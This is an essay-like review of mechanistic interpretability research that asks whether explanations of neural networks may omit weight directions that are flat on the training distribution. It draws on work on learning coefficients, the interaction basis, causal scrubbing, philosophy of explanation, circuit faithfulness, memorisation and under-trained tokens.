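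One way to find out how much of a trained network's flatness comes from the data is to count the independent weight directions that affect its outputs on a given set of inputs. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) calls this count the batch functional dimension, and calls its largest value over all finite sets of inputs the functional dimension. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, measured versions of both for networks that classify handwritten digits. During training, the count on the training images fell, while the largest count over all possible inputs stayed close to the total number of parameters.

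In these networks, symmetries that hold everywhere account for only a small part of the flatness. Most of the directions that were flat on digits mattered for some other input, and the researchers report that corrupted or highly random inputs can bring the count to its maximum. Someone who only wants to classify digits may have no interest in such inputs. The experiments don't show whether similar proportions hold for large language models.

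Related evidence comes from a small language model, though it concerns the ordinary loss. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights of individual attention heads on different kinds of text. On code, the loss was significantly less sensitive to changes in the second layer's "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of tokens, than to changes in its induction heads. The two induction heads had nearly identical sensitivities on the general training data, but on code one was clearly more sensitive than the other. The same weights can therefore be closer to flat on one dataset than on another.

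### Flatness at a finite tolerance

Exact zeros are rare in trained networks, so a researcher has to decide how large a change in the outputs to ignore. This tolerance, ε, is the largest acceptable behavioural loss. If a neuron's activations are typically about 0.01 on D and feed directly into the output, changing its outgoing weight by 1 changes the output by about 0.01, which gives a loss of about 0.0001. The weight direction then counts as flat for changes of up to 1 either way if ε is 0.0001, but only up to 0.1 if ε is 0.000001.

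Tolerance also affects which terms of the loss matter. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight w, whose original value is zero, and the loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴,

where c is a small positive constant. A network whose two outputs on every input are cw and w², for instance, has exactly this behavioural loss. The Hessian sees only the first term, since the second has zero curvature at w = 0.

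The two terms are equal when c²w² = w⁴, so they cross over at |w| = c, where the total loss is 2c⁴. If ε is much smaller than c⁴, the first term dominates and w can range over approximately |w| < √ε/c. If ε is much larger than c⁴, the second dominates and the range is approximately |w| < ε^(1/4). (Bushnaq and colleagues print the crossover as c^(1/4), which doesn't match their formula for the loss.)

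If c = 0.1, then c⁴ = 0.0001. For a tolerance of 0.000001, the Hessian predicts that w can move by up to 0.01, which is almost exactly right. For a tolerance of 0.01, it predicts a limit of 1, but the true limit is about 0.31. At w = 1 the loss would be 1.01, about a hundred times the tolerance. A direction can therefore look very flat at the original weights even when removing it entirely would change the outputs on D substantially.

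Bushnaq and colleagues consider the choice of ε an open problem and suggest basing it on the question being studied. For example, if several networks learned the same task from different random starting points, ε could be about as large as the variation between them.

### Counting the parameters that matter

Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weight space around the original weights where the behavioural loss is below ε. The faster this volume shrinks as ε falls, the more the data constrain the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the rate with

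λ(ε) = ε × d log V(ε)/dε.

If V(ε) is proportional to a power of ε, then λ(ε) is the exponent. A weight w with loss w² has to stay within √ε of zero to keep the loss below ε, so its volume is 2√ε and λ is 1/2. A completely free weight adds nothing to λ. If N_free of a network's N weight directions are free and the loss rises quadratically along the others, then λ = (N − N_free)/2. The effective parameter count is 2λ, which in this case is N − N_free.

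The two-weight network has an effective parameter count of 1, since only the sum of its weights matters on D. For c²w² + w⁴, the count is 1 at tolerances far below c⁴ and 1/2 at tolerances far above it, because a fourth power constrains a weight more loosely than a square does.

Shrinking ε to zero near a single minimum gives the local learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced this quantity, drawing on singular learning theory, which studies statistical models where many parameter settings are equivalent. The original version uses the training loss in the limit of unlimited data. Bushnaq and colleagues use the behavioural loss instead and keep ε above zero, so that a network implementing an algorithm plus a little noise counts as equivalent to one implementing the algorithm without noise. Singular learning theory also predicts that idealised Bayesian learning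 favours solutions with low coefficients, which gives some reason to expect many flat directions in trained networks. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, however, that applying this prediction to real networks takes extra work.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyzes a tiny network that represents features of its input as directions in a two-dimensional space. One solution arranges five features as the corners of a pentagon and has a coefficient of 7. Another arranges six features as the corners of a hexagon and has a lower loss and a coefficient of 8.5. The hexagon uses three parameters that were free in the pentagon (two weights and a bias), which raises the coefficient by 3/2. Researchers can calculate exact values for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026)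 gives only an upper bound even for networks with three layers, so researchers have to estimate the coefficient for larger ones.

Flat directions can also interfere with one another. If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights start at 0, changing either one alone leaves the loss at 0, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1. The loss is zero only along the two axes, and the effective parameter count is 1 even though each direction is flat on its own. A researcher who checks flat directions one at a time and then removes them all could change the network's behaviour even on D.

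### From flat directions to a new description

Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis as a description that leaves out flat directions. It works on activations. The activations of a layer with 100 neurons are a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the neurons are only one possible choice of axes. The method picks new axes for each layer and drops those that don't contribute to the network's computation on D.

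In the local version, which the researchers tested most, the procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each layer before the last, it has two main steps:

1. Record the layer's activations over D and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, second most and so on. Drop the directions with essentially no variation, and rescale the others so that all vary equally.
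2. Calculate, for every input in D, how the next layer's new coordinates respond to each remaining direction. Rotate the axes to line up with the strongest responses, drop the directions with no response, and scale the rest by their importance.

The first step removes flatness due to dependent activations, and the second removes flatness due to dependent gradients. In the two-weight network, the inputs never vary along (1, −1), so the first step drops that direction and keeps (1, 1), which corresponds to the weights (3.5, 3.5). The method doesn't use the freedom that comes from synchronised neurons. Its derivation also makes two approximations, averaging activations and gradients separately and treating the layers as roughly independent.

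Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that the new axes would be fewer in number and have fewer interactions between layers. If each axis affected only a few axes in the next layer, a person might be able to follow the computation step by step.

### Results on toy models

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) compared the method with principal component analysis (PCA), which amounts to using only the method's first step. They counted how many interactions they could remove, smallest first, before a network's performance fell below a set threshold.

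Their first test used five small transformers that add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Networks typically solve this task by representing the numbers as waves of several frequencies, so the researchers knew what structure to look for. Across the five models, PCA kept 14 mid-network directions that seemed to have no effect on later layers, while the new basis kept 3. Keeping accuracy above 99.9% took fewer interactions with the new basis than with PCA in all five attention layers, but in only three of the five MLP layers. The new directions weren't clearly better at isolating single frequencies. In the simplest model, groups of strongly interacting directions mostly matched the different frequencies, but the researchers chose this example by hand, and the grouping was unreliable in the other models.

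The second test used small networks that classify photographs into ten categories. They were right only about 47% of the time, compared with 41% for a simple method that works directly on pixels, so they probably did little sophisticated computation. Here the new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer of all five networks. One network stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy with 25 interactions between each pair of layers.

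The method also found a single direction in each layer that distinguishes animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. In the final layer, this direction alone ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, close to the full network's 94.6%. Replacing the direction's activation with its average for the true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation that the direction represents this distinction. But the category explained only 54% of the direction's variation, so the rest could be noise or a second function.

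### Results on language models

The results were much weaker on two language models, TinyStories-1M (about 1 million parameters) and GPT2-small (about 85 million). In GPT2-small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variation in the first four directions the researchers examined. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One direction was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its intermediate values. The PCA directions were about equally hard to interpret.

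Both bases let the researchers remove 80 to 95% of GPT2-small's interactions while raising its loss by less than 0.1, an increase they describe as relatively large. The new basis did slightly better, but the differences were noisy. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Apollo Research's short summary of its own work, counts this as no improvement. On TinyStories-1M, the new basis was consistently sparser in the attention and MLP layers. This might be because the model is smaller, or because the researchers could use more data for it (10 million tokens for the second step, compared with 512,000 for GPT2-small). They didn't repeat the GPT2-small test with more data because even a gain like the one on TinyStories-1M would not have made the model understandable.

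The researchers suspect that the problem was their initial assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The pentagon solution, for example, represents five features in two dimensions. The activations vary in both dimensions and later computation uses both, so neither step of the method drops anything. The method can only choose two perpendicular axes, each of which mixes several features. A better method would need five directions, which no rotation of two axes can provide. The researchers had left superposition out to try the simplest version of their theory first.

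Other explanations are possible. In the discussion of Apollo Research's summary, one commenter wondered whether the method misses important connections because an attention head that already puts almost all its attention on one position barely responds to small changes. Another replied that measuring the response along a path of activations, instead of at a single point, had given similar results, and also blamed superposition.

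The failure on language models is therefore weak evidence about whether explanations may leave out flat directions. The method as tested didn't discard much automatically, because by default it treated a principal component as zero only if its value was below 10⁻¹⁵, and few directions in a language model are likely to be that flat over millions of tokens. The disappointing results mostly concern the axes it chose for the directions it kept. A method that handled superposition might discard the same directions and produce a much more readable description.

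Success wouldn't have settled whether explaining a network on a chosen input distribution is enough, either. The interaction basis works perfectly on the two-weight network, reducing it to a single direction with an obvious meaning. But the resulting description still predicts 0 on the input (1, −1), where the network outputs −3.

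## The argument for discarding flat directions, premise by premise

A defender of the simplified two-weight network can reply that it was only meant to explain D, which contains nothing but (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Extended to any network, this reply becomes an argument in six steps:

1. Every mechanistic explanation explains a network's behaviour on some inputs.
2. An explanation is good to the extent that it preserves the behaviour on those inputs.
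3. Moving the weights along a flat direction leaves the behaviour on D unchanged.
4. So an explanation of behaviour on D loses nothing by omitting flat directions.
5. Nothing beyond the behaviour on D needs explaining.
6. So omitting flat directions is legitimate without qualification.

Researchers have defended parts of this argument. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing around something close to steps 1 and 2, since its hypotheses explain an average over a dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues come close to steps 3 and 4 when they treat parameters that don't affect the behavioural loss as obstacles to understanding. Neither group argues for step 5. Bushnaq and colleagues worry that weights they count as free might affect the network's outputs outside the training data. They answer that weight decay tends to push such weights towards zero. This is a prediction about training and gives no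 reason to ignore those outputs.

Step 3 is true by definition if a direction is exactly flat. If it is only nearly flat, the average change could be small even though the change on a rare input is large.

### From swapped activations to altered weights

Causal scrubbing swaps activations, not weights, so it supports a claim about weights only indirectly. Activations and weights are connected through a neuron's total input, w·a(x), where w is the neuron's incoming weights and a(x) is the activations that the input x produces. Causal scrubbing replaces a(x) with a(x′), the activations from another input, while moving along a flat direction replaces w with w + v. In the simplest case, v·a(x) = 0 for every x in D, so the neuron's total input stays the same. Both procedures are ways to find what can vary without affecting the behaviour on D.

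Redwood Research's rules provide a more direct connection by allowing a researcher to explain a function f′ in place of a function f if the two agree on every input. If "every input" means every member of D, a network whose weights have moved along an exactly flat direction is an acceptable substitute for the original. The researcher may as well pick the substitute that is easiest to describe.

However, causal scrubbing can give a different result for the substitute than for the original network. Suppose the hypothesis is that only the first input number matters in the two-weight network. To test this on (1, 1), causal scrubbing replaces the second number with one drawn from D. Half the time the replacement is −1. With the original weights, (2, 5), the output then drops from 7 to −3, so the hypothesis fails. With the weights (7, 0), the output is always 7, so the hypothesis passes. The two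 networks behave identically on D, but causal scrubbing distinguishes them because it combines parts of different inputs.

The connection between activations and weights therefore holds for claims about a network's outputs. For claims about the steps that produce them, it also requires assuming that networks with the same outputs on D have the same explanation. This is a strong assumption, because a lookup table that lists the network's output for every input in D preserves its behaviour on D but describes no computation. Redwood Research mentions such tables as a trivial rewrite that its rules allow.

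### The case for the argument

Every experiment on a network uses only some inputs, and a researcher can't observe how the network behaves on the others. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, a commenter suggested also testing interventions that *should* change the behaviour if a hypothesis is right. The reply was that such interventions might move the model so far from its usual distribution that a correct explanation of its usual workings would fail. On this view, how a model works on its distribution can be studied on its own, and an explanation of it shouldn't be rejected for failing elsewhere.

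Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend a similar view of activations. A network's inputs usually produce only some of the activation patterns that its neurons could hold. They argue that someone who wants to understand how the network computes should be interested in the variation that inputs actually cause. In one of their examples, a tiny network copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the weights from them to the output are 0, 2 and 1. The weight of 2 has no effect because the second neuron is always zero.

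In this example, though, the second neuron is zero on every possible input, so omitting its weight from the explanation can't lead to a wrong prediction. Omitting w₃ from the explanation of the small adding network can lead to wrong predictions on some inputs. The example therefore supports leaving out only what no input can activate, which is less than step 4 claims.

An explanation shorter than the network has to omit something. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) describes the field as looking for "faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. But a simplification can omit details and still cover every input. "It adds its three inputs" is shorter than a list of the adding network's weights and activations, and it is true of that network on every input. The need for brevity justifies omitting something, but it doesn't show that we should omit whatever D leaves unused.

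The best reason for limiting an explanation is that some of what a network computes is noise. A network with random, untrained weights still produces an output for every input, and an exact explanation would have to account for all of those outputs, even though Redwood Research describes such a model as doing "nothing interesting". Trained networks contain noise too. Bushnaq and colleagues point to transformers that learned to add numbers and take a remainder, and that perform better when certain parts are removed.

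Someone still has to decide what counts as noise. If a rule of thumb always works on D, the components that suppress it on other inputs look just like leftovers from training.

### Three kinds of relativity

Step 1 is hard to deny but ambiguous, because an explanation can be relative to a set of inputs, to a probability distribution or to a question.

A claim relative to a set of inputs has to be true of every input in the set. The XOR function, for example, takes two binary digits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has only four possible inputs, so a researcher can check an explanation on all of them, and it doesn't matter how often each occurs. A proof that covers a finite set of inputs is relative only to that set, which could contain every input the network accepts.

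An average score also depends on how probable each input is. Suppose an explanation predicts an XOR network's output correctly on three of the four inputs and wrongly on (1, 1), so it is false as a claim about all four. Its accuracy is 75% if the inputs are equally common, 99% if (1, 1) makes up 1% of D, and 10% if (1, 1) makes up 90%.

Flatness can depend only on which inputs are in D, or also on their probabilities. Moving along an exactly flat direction doesn't change the output on any input in D, so the probabilities don't matter as long as none is zero. They do matter if the direction is only nearly flat, because the behavioural loss is an average over D.

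The question matters because the same network can do many things on the same inputs. Causal scrubbing, for instance, can explain quantities other than a network's loss. Redwood Research gives the example of earlier work on neurons that detect curves in images, where the quantity to explain was the correlation between how strongly a neuron responds and whether a curve is close to a certain angle. Narrowing the question can also create flat directions. If we only ask which of two quotation marks a model scores higher, a change that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the answer. It would affect the behavioural loss if that loss compared the scores themselves.

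Step 1 is therefore true but weak. It is compatible with an explanation that holds for all inputs, and it doesn't imply that an explanation covering a few inputs is as good as one covering many.

### Woodward on invariance

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem, because most generalisations in biology or economics have exceptions and hold only under certain conditions. James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that such generalisations can still explain if they are invariant, meaning that they continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables they mention. An intervention changes one variable in such a way that any effect on the outcome comes through that variable. An invariant generalisation lets us answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The ideal gas law, for example, can explain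 a gas's pressure because it also gives the pressure the gas would have had at another temperature.

Woodward explicitly does not require a generalisation to hold under *all* interventions. This helps defenders of distribution-relative explanations, since an explanation with a limited range is still an explanation. But that range must consist of interventions, and a list of observed cases is not enough. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but forcing its needle to a low reading doesn't cause one, because atmospheric pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

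Correlations in D can mislead in the same way. On both members of D, the two-weight network's output is seven times its first number. But changing (1, 1) to (2, 1), which is not in D, raises the output from 7 to 9, not to 14. So the correlation, like the one between barometers and storms, doesn't hold under intervention. In general, if two features always occur together in D, testing the effect of changing only one of them requires an input outside D.

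If the third number is always zero in D, removing the adding network's flat direction produces the explanation "it adds the first two numbers", which passes Woodward's test. The explanation holds under any change to either of those numbers. It is false only if the third number changes, and it doesn't mention that number. The other network also has a flat direction, but removing it can produce an explanation that fails the test.

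Woodward's later paper with Christopher Hitchcock, *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003), gives a reason to include the third number anyway. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that explanations are deeper when they remain true under a wider range of interventions. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, h = 4.9t² in metres and seconds. It is accurate near the Earth's surface but wrong on Mars. Newton's laws cover both planets because they include the planet's mass and radius, which are fixed background in Galileo's law. The third number in the adding network is part of the background in the same way, and w₃ describes how the output depends on it.

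Hitchcock and Woodward also consider adding a term to Galileo's law that equals zero at a chosen list of heights but not in between. The altered law is exactly right at the listed heights and wrong at nearly all others. They conclude that it explains nothing, even at the heights where it works, and suggest that an explanatory relationship should hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. This counts against step 2 if D is a scattered sample, because an explanation could preserve the behaviour on every member of D and still be wrong nearly everywhere else, like the altered law. How to apply the requirement to text is less clear, because a sentence has no obvious neighbourhood.

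Depth can't be the only standard. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that if the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, high-level explanations will always rank below detailed ones. The best explanation of a neural network would then be its full list of weights. The defender can fairly ask where the demand for more depth should stop.

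### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Step 2 makes preserving behaviour the measure of a good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard criteria of this kind pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, run each one as a separate network, and keep those that computed XOR perfectly.

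They found 85 perfect circuits. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each algorithm's intermediate values might be. They found 159 perfect matches, as measured by interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

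The number of inputs makes this less surprising. With 18 connection weights, one output and only four exact XOR inputs, the network has at least 14 directions with zero curvature. (The training data also included slightly noisy versions of the inputs, which can constrain the weights further.)

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but could still leave more than one explanation, and the decline was not statistically significant beyond four gates.

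These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, so a large count can include many small variations. A network may also compute something in several ways at once, so more than one circuit could be correct. The networks are tiny, and in a larger one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

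In the copying network that Wu and colleagues discuss, two explanations can both get perfect scores. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden neurons hold (1, 0, 1). Swapping in the value 5 at the third neuron changes the output to 5, which suggests that this neuron carries the value. But swapping in 5 along a direction that combines the first two neurons equally changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1, which is also 5.

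Makelov and colleagues had called the second result an illusion because it relies on a neuron that is otherwise always zero. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about the network's geometry, and hold that a perfect score makes an explanation faithful to how the network behaves "under the set of interventions we perform". The dispute matters for flat directions because the weight of 2 is flat. Setting that weight to zero would never change the network's ordinary output, but the second swap would then give 1 instead of 5, so deleting a flat weight can change which explanations pass.

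Méloux and colleagues accept that having many explanations may not be a problem. Someone who only wants to predict or control the behaviour can use any explanation that works, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. If they are right, step 2 is an acceptable standard for whether an explanation is useful on D. It is a much less plausible standard for whether an explanation has found the steps the network actually takes, since two accounts of those steps can disagree and still score 100%.

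### When scores prefer the worse circuit

Step 2 also assumes that researchers can measure how well an explanation preserves behaviour. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared two measures that one would expect to agree. The first, a faithfulness score based on KL divergence, compared the circuit's full range of probabilities with the intact model's. The second was the circuit's performance on new prompts, which for most tasks meant how often it gave the same answer as the model. They called it a misranking when, of two circuits, the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

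They ran four automated circuit-finding methods on four tasks in small language models, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method. They scored each circuit under resampling, mean and zero ablation of everything outside it. The second measure used resampling throughout.

| Method | Misranked pairs, resampling | Misranked pairs, mean | Misranked pairs, zero |
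|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank at most half of the pairs, so the scores with zeros were not much better than random choice. With resampling, the preferred circuit was worse by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and each task had 100 test prompts, so chance probably accounts for some of the reversals.

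The two measures can also disagree because they measure different things. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, and a circuit reverses them, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the top answer changes. If the model gives 99% and 1% and the circuit gives 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.18, but the top answer stays the same. Neither measure is always the right one, and step 2 doesn't specify which to use.

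Geng and colleagues have another explanation for the reversals. Replacing the signals from outside a circuit changes the conditions in which it operates, and this disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs in which the reversal appeared on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the original signals, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 of the pairs, the better circuit ranked higher on faithfulness on both sets with at least one combination. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

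This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem, at least in the selected pairs. But the researchers acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it wouldn't have computed, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the real mechanism. The study therefore shows that scores can be wrong about behaviour, but it doesn't establish how often they are wrong about mechanisms.

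Exactly flat directions avoid this difficulty. Moving along one doesn't cut a circuit off from the rest of the network and doesn't change any output on D, so the KL divergence is zero and the answers always agree. The difficulty returns when a direction is only nearly flat, or when a researcher has removed the flat directions and has to choose between explanations of what remains.

### Why step 6 needs step 5

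Step 4 is sound if an explanation is only about a network's outputs on D. Moving along an exactly flat direction changes none of those outputs, so describing the direction doesn't help explain them. This is true even if D is small or unrepresentative.

If the explanation is about the network's steps, step 4 of the argument needs a stricter notion of flatness, in which a flat direction also leaves the outputs unchanged under the interventions the researcher uses to identify those steps. In the two-weight network, allowing swaps of single numbers adds the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the direction (1, −1) is no longer flat. In the adding network, w₃ stays flat under such swaps. The stricter notion lets a researcher omit fewer directions, but makes the omissions easier to defend.

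Neither version implies step 6 on its own, because step 4 covers only explanations of behaviour on D and step 6 drops that restriction. Someone could accept that "it adds the first two numbers" is a perfect explanation when the third number is zero, and still need w₃ to predict the output on (1, 3, 5). Step 6 follows only if nobody needs an explanation of behaviour outside D, which is what step 5 claims. Step 5 is about people's purposes, so measuring the network's behaviour on D can't establish it.

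Step 5 is sometimes true. An XOR network wired to two switches will only receive four inputs, so D can contain all of them. Someone investigating why a model gave a particular answer last week may not care about other prompts. Step 5 is false for anyone who has to predict what a model will do on inputs outside D, as safety researchers often do.

A defender could drop step 5 and keep the qualification, concluding that omitting flat directions is legitimate for people who only need the behaviour on D explained. This follows from step 4. But anyone who later relies on the explanation has to know what was in D, and the simplified description doesn't contain that information. For example, "multiply the sum by 3.5" doesn't specify that the two numbers were always equal in D.

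## What flat directions do on rare and unseen inputs

Moving the weights along a flat direction barely changes a network's average behaviour on D. That average only weakly constrains what the network does on an input that is very rare in D, and doesn't constrain what it does on an input that D lacks. Simple arithmetic shows how much the behaviour on such inputs could change, and experiments on trained networks show that some of the changes are large.

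### What a small average error guarantees

The behavioural loss averages squared errors over inputs, so the rarer an input is, the less the loss limits the error on it. Suppose altering a network's weights gives a behavioural loss of at most e on D. An input with probability p contributes p times its squared error to this average. Other inputs can't cancel that contribution because squared errors are never negative, so the squared error on that input is at most e/p.

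If e is 0.0001, an input that makes up a tenth of D can have a squared error of at most 0.001, so its output can change by at most about 0.03. For an input with a probability of one in a million, the limit is 100, so the output could change by as much as 10, enough to turn the two-weight network's output of 7 into −3.

A similar limit applies when the inputs come from a new distribution. If no input is more than M times as likely as it was in D, the average squared error on the new distribution is at most M times e. Suppose 1% of D is French and the rest is English, and a model's users write half their prompts in French but otherwise write the same kinds of text. Each French input is then 50 times as likely as before and each English input about half as likely, so M is 50 and the average squared error is at most 0.005.

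The error on inputs outside D has no such limit, because those inputs have zero probability in D. The adding networks with weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 7) give the same output when the third number is zero, but on (1, 3, 5) the squared error is 30² = 900, and raising w₃ above 7 would increase it further.

Rare inputs in D are a problem only for nearly flat directions, since e = 0 for an exactly flat one. But researchers calculate flatness from a sample. A sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including a particular one-in-a-million input, so a direction that is exactly flat on the sample may still matter for inputs the sample missed.

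### Memorised text in nearly flat directions

These limits are worst cases, and real networks might never come near them. Memorised text is a good way to check this. Language models can recite some passages of their training data word for word, and each passage is a tiny fraction of the data. Weights that only help a model recite one passage should therefore be nearly flat on D.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, including Lucius Bushnaq, tested what happens when the flattest parts of a model's weights are removed. The full Hessian of a large model is too big to calculate, so they approximated it with K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC finds the main directions among the activations that enter the matrix and among the gradients at its output. Each pair of an activation direction and a gradient direction defines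 one component of the matrix, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the component's curvature. This is the curvature of KL divergence, the version of the behavioural loss that Bushnaq and colleagues suggest for language models.

Earlier research had linked memorised examples with *high* curvature, because a small change to the right weights can disrupt the model's recitation of them. Merullo and colleagues explain how this is consistent with low average curvature. Suppose D has 1,000 examples. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every example has an average curvature of 1, while one with a curvature of 100 on a single memorised example and zero on the rest has an average of only 0.1. The second direction is ten times flatter on average, although it is a hundred times more sharply curved on the memorised example.

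The researchers collected statistics from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights and public training data. They edited two weight matrices in each of three MLP layers. In each matrix, they kept the most sharply curved components, which made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero. To measure recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on historical quotations, which they had not used when choosing the layers to edit.

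| Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School maths word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical deduction with five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

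The edit almost eliminated recitation but hardly harmed logical reasoning. More surprisingly, it also damaged arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need weight directions that few inputs use. They also accept that these directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure. Either way, an explanation that left out the removed components would miss much of how this model does arithmetic.

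Accuracy generally fell more on rarer facts. It fell by 78% relative to the unedited model on companies' chief executives, but changed by only a few points on countries' largest cities. The frequency ranking is rough because it came from an earlier model with different training data.

Removing these components made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. A researcher who accepted only a small increase would have kept many of them, so the experiment is mainly a reason not to assume that a weight with low curvature does nothing useful.

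In image classifiers, the same edit removed something much closer to noise. Merullo and colleagues trained a network on photographs after replacing 10% of the labels with random ones, which it could learn only by memorising. The edit reduced the share of random labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised its accuracy on new photographs from 67.0% to 71.7%. Someone explaining how the network recognises objects could reasonably leave out the removed components, but would need them to explain why it mislabels a particular photograph.

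### How the choice of data changes the result

K-FAC only approximates the curvature, so Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated it exactly, one layer at a time, in much smaller networks. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about 45 of the most sharply curved directions in the first layer, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed near its maximum, but it gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it had been trained on. In the last layer, the same procedure couldn't separate the two kinds of image.

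The result also depended on the images used to calculate the curvature. In another experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. In one of the later layers, curvature calculated from correctly labelled photographs clearly separated the general skill from the memorised errors. Including the mislabelled photographs weakened the separation. A researcher who cleans a dataset before looking for flat directions may therefore get a neater explanation partly because the cleaning has hidden some of what the network learned.

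Bernstein and colleagues found cases where removing nearly flat directions helped. A small transformer had learned a general method for a family of prediction tasks and then overfitted to the tasks in its training data. Removing low-curvature components from one MLP layer restored about half of the performance the model had lost on new tasks because of overfitting.

But useful features can be nearly flat too. The researchers analysed a linear model with some useful input features and d noise features of variance 1, which the model can use to memorise wrong labels. If n is the number of training examples and r the number of useful features, a useful feature becomes mixed with the noise when its variance is below

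1 + √(d/(n − r)).

With 100 noise features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Below this threshold, removing flat directions also removes part of the useful feature. When few labels are wrong, keeping every direction gives the best predictions. We therefore can't tell from curvature alone which of the flattest directions are noise.

### Tokens that training never used

Memorised passages are rare in the training data, but a language model can also receive tokens that its training data never contained. Its vocabulary comes from a tokenizer, which developers usually build from a separate, smaller body of text, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever occur in training.

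A model represents each input token with a list of weights, called its input embedding, and uses those weights only when the token occurs. If a token is absent from D, every weight in its input embedding is exactly flat on D, just as w₃ is when the third number is always zero. This holds only if the model has separate weights for reading and predicting tokens. The weights for predicting an absent token do affect behaviour on D, because the model has to give that token a low probability.

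Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in a wide range of models. The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token notorious for causing strange behaviour. They ranked each vocabulary by signs of poor training, such as unusually small input embeddings, and tested roughly the top 2% with prompts that lead a model to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. Such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 2,540 tokens tested were under-trained by this measure.

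The training data can matter more than the vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test only in GPT-J. Land and Bartolo think GPT-J has more under-trained tokens because its training data differ more from the data used to build the tokenizer.

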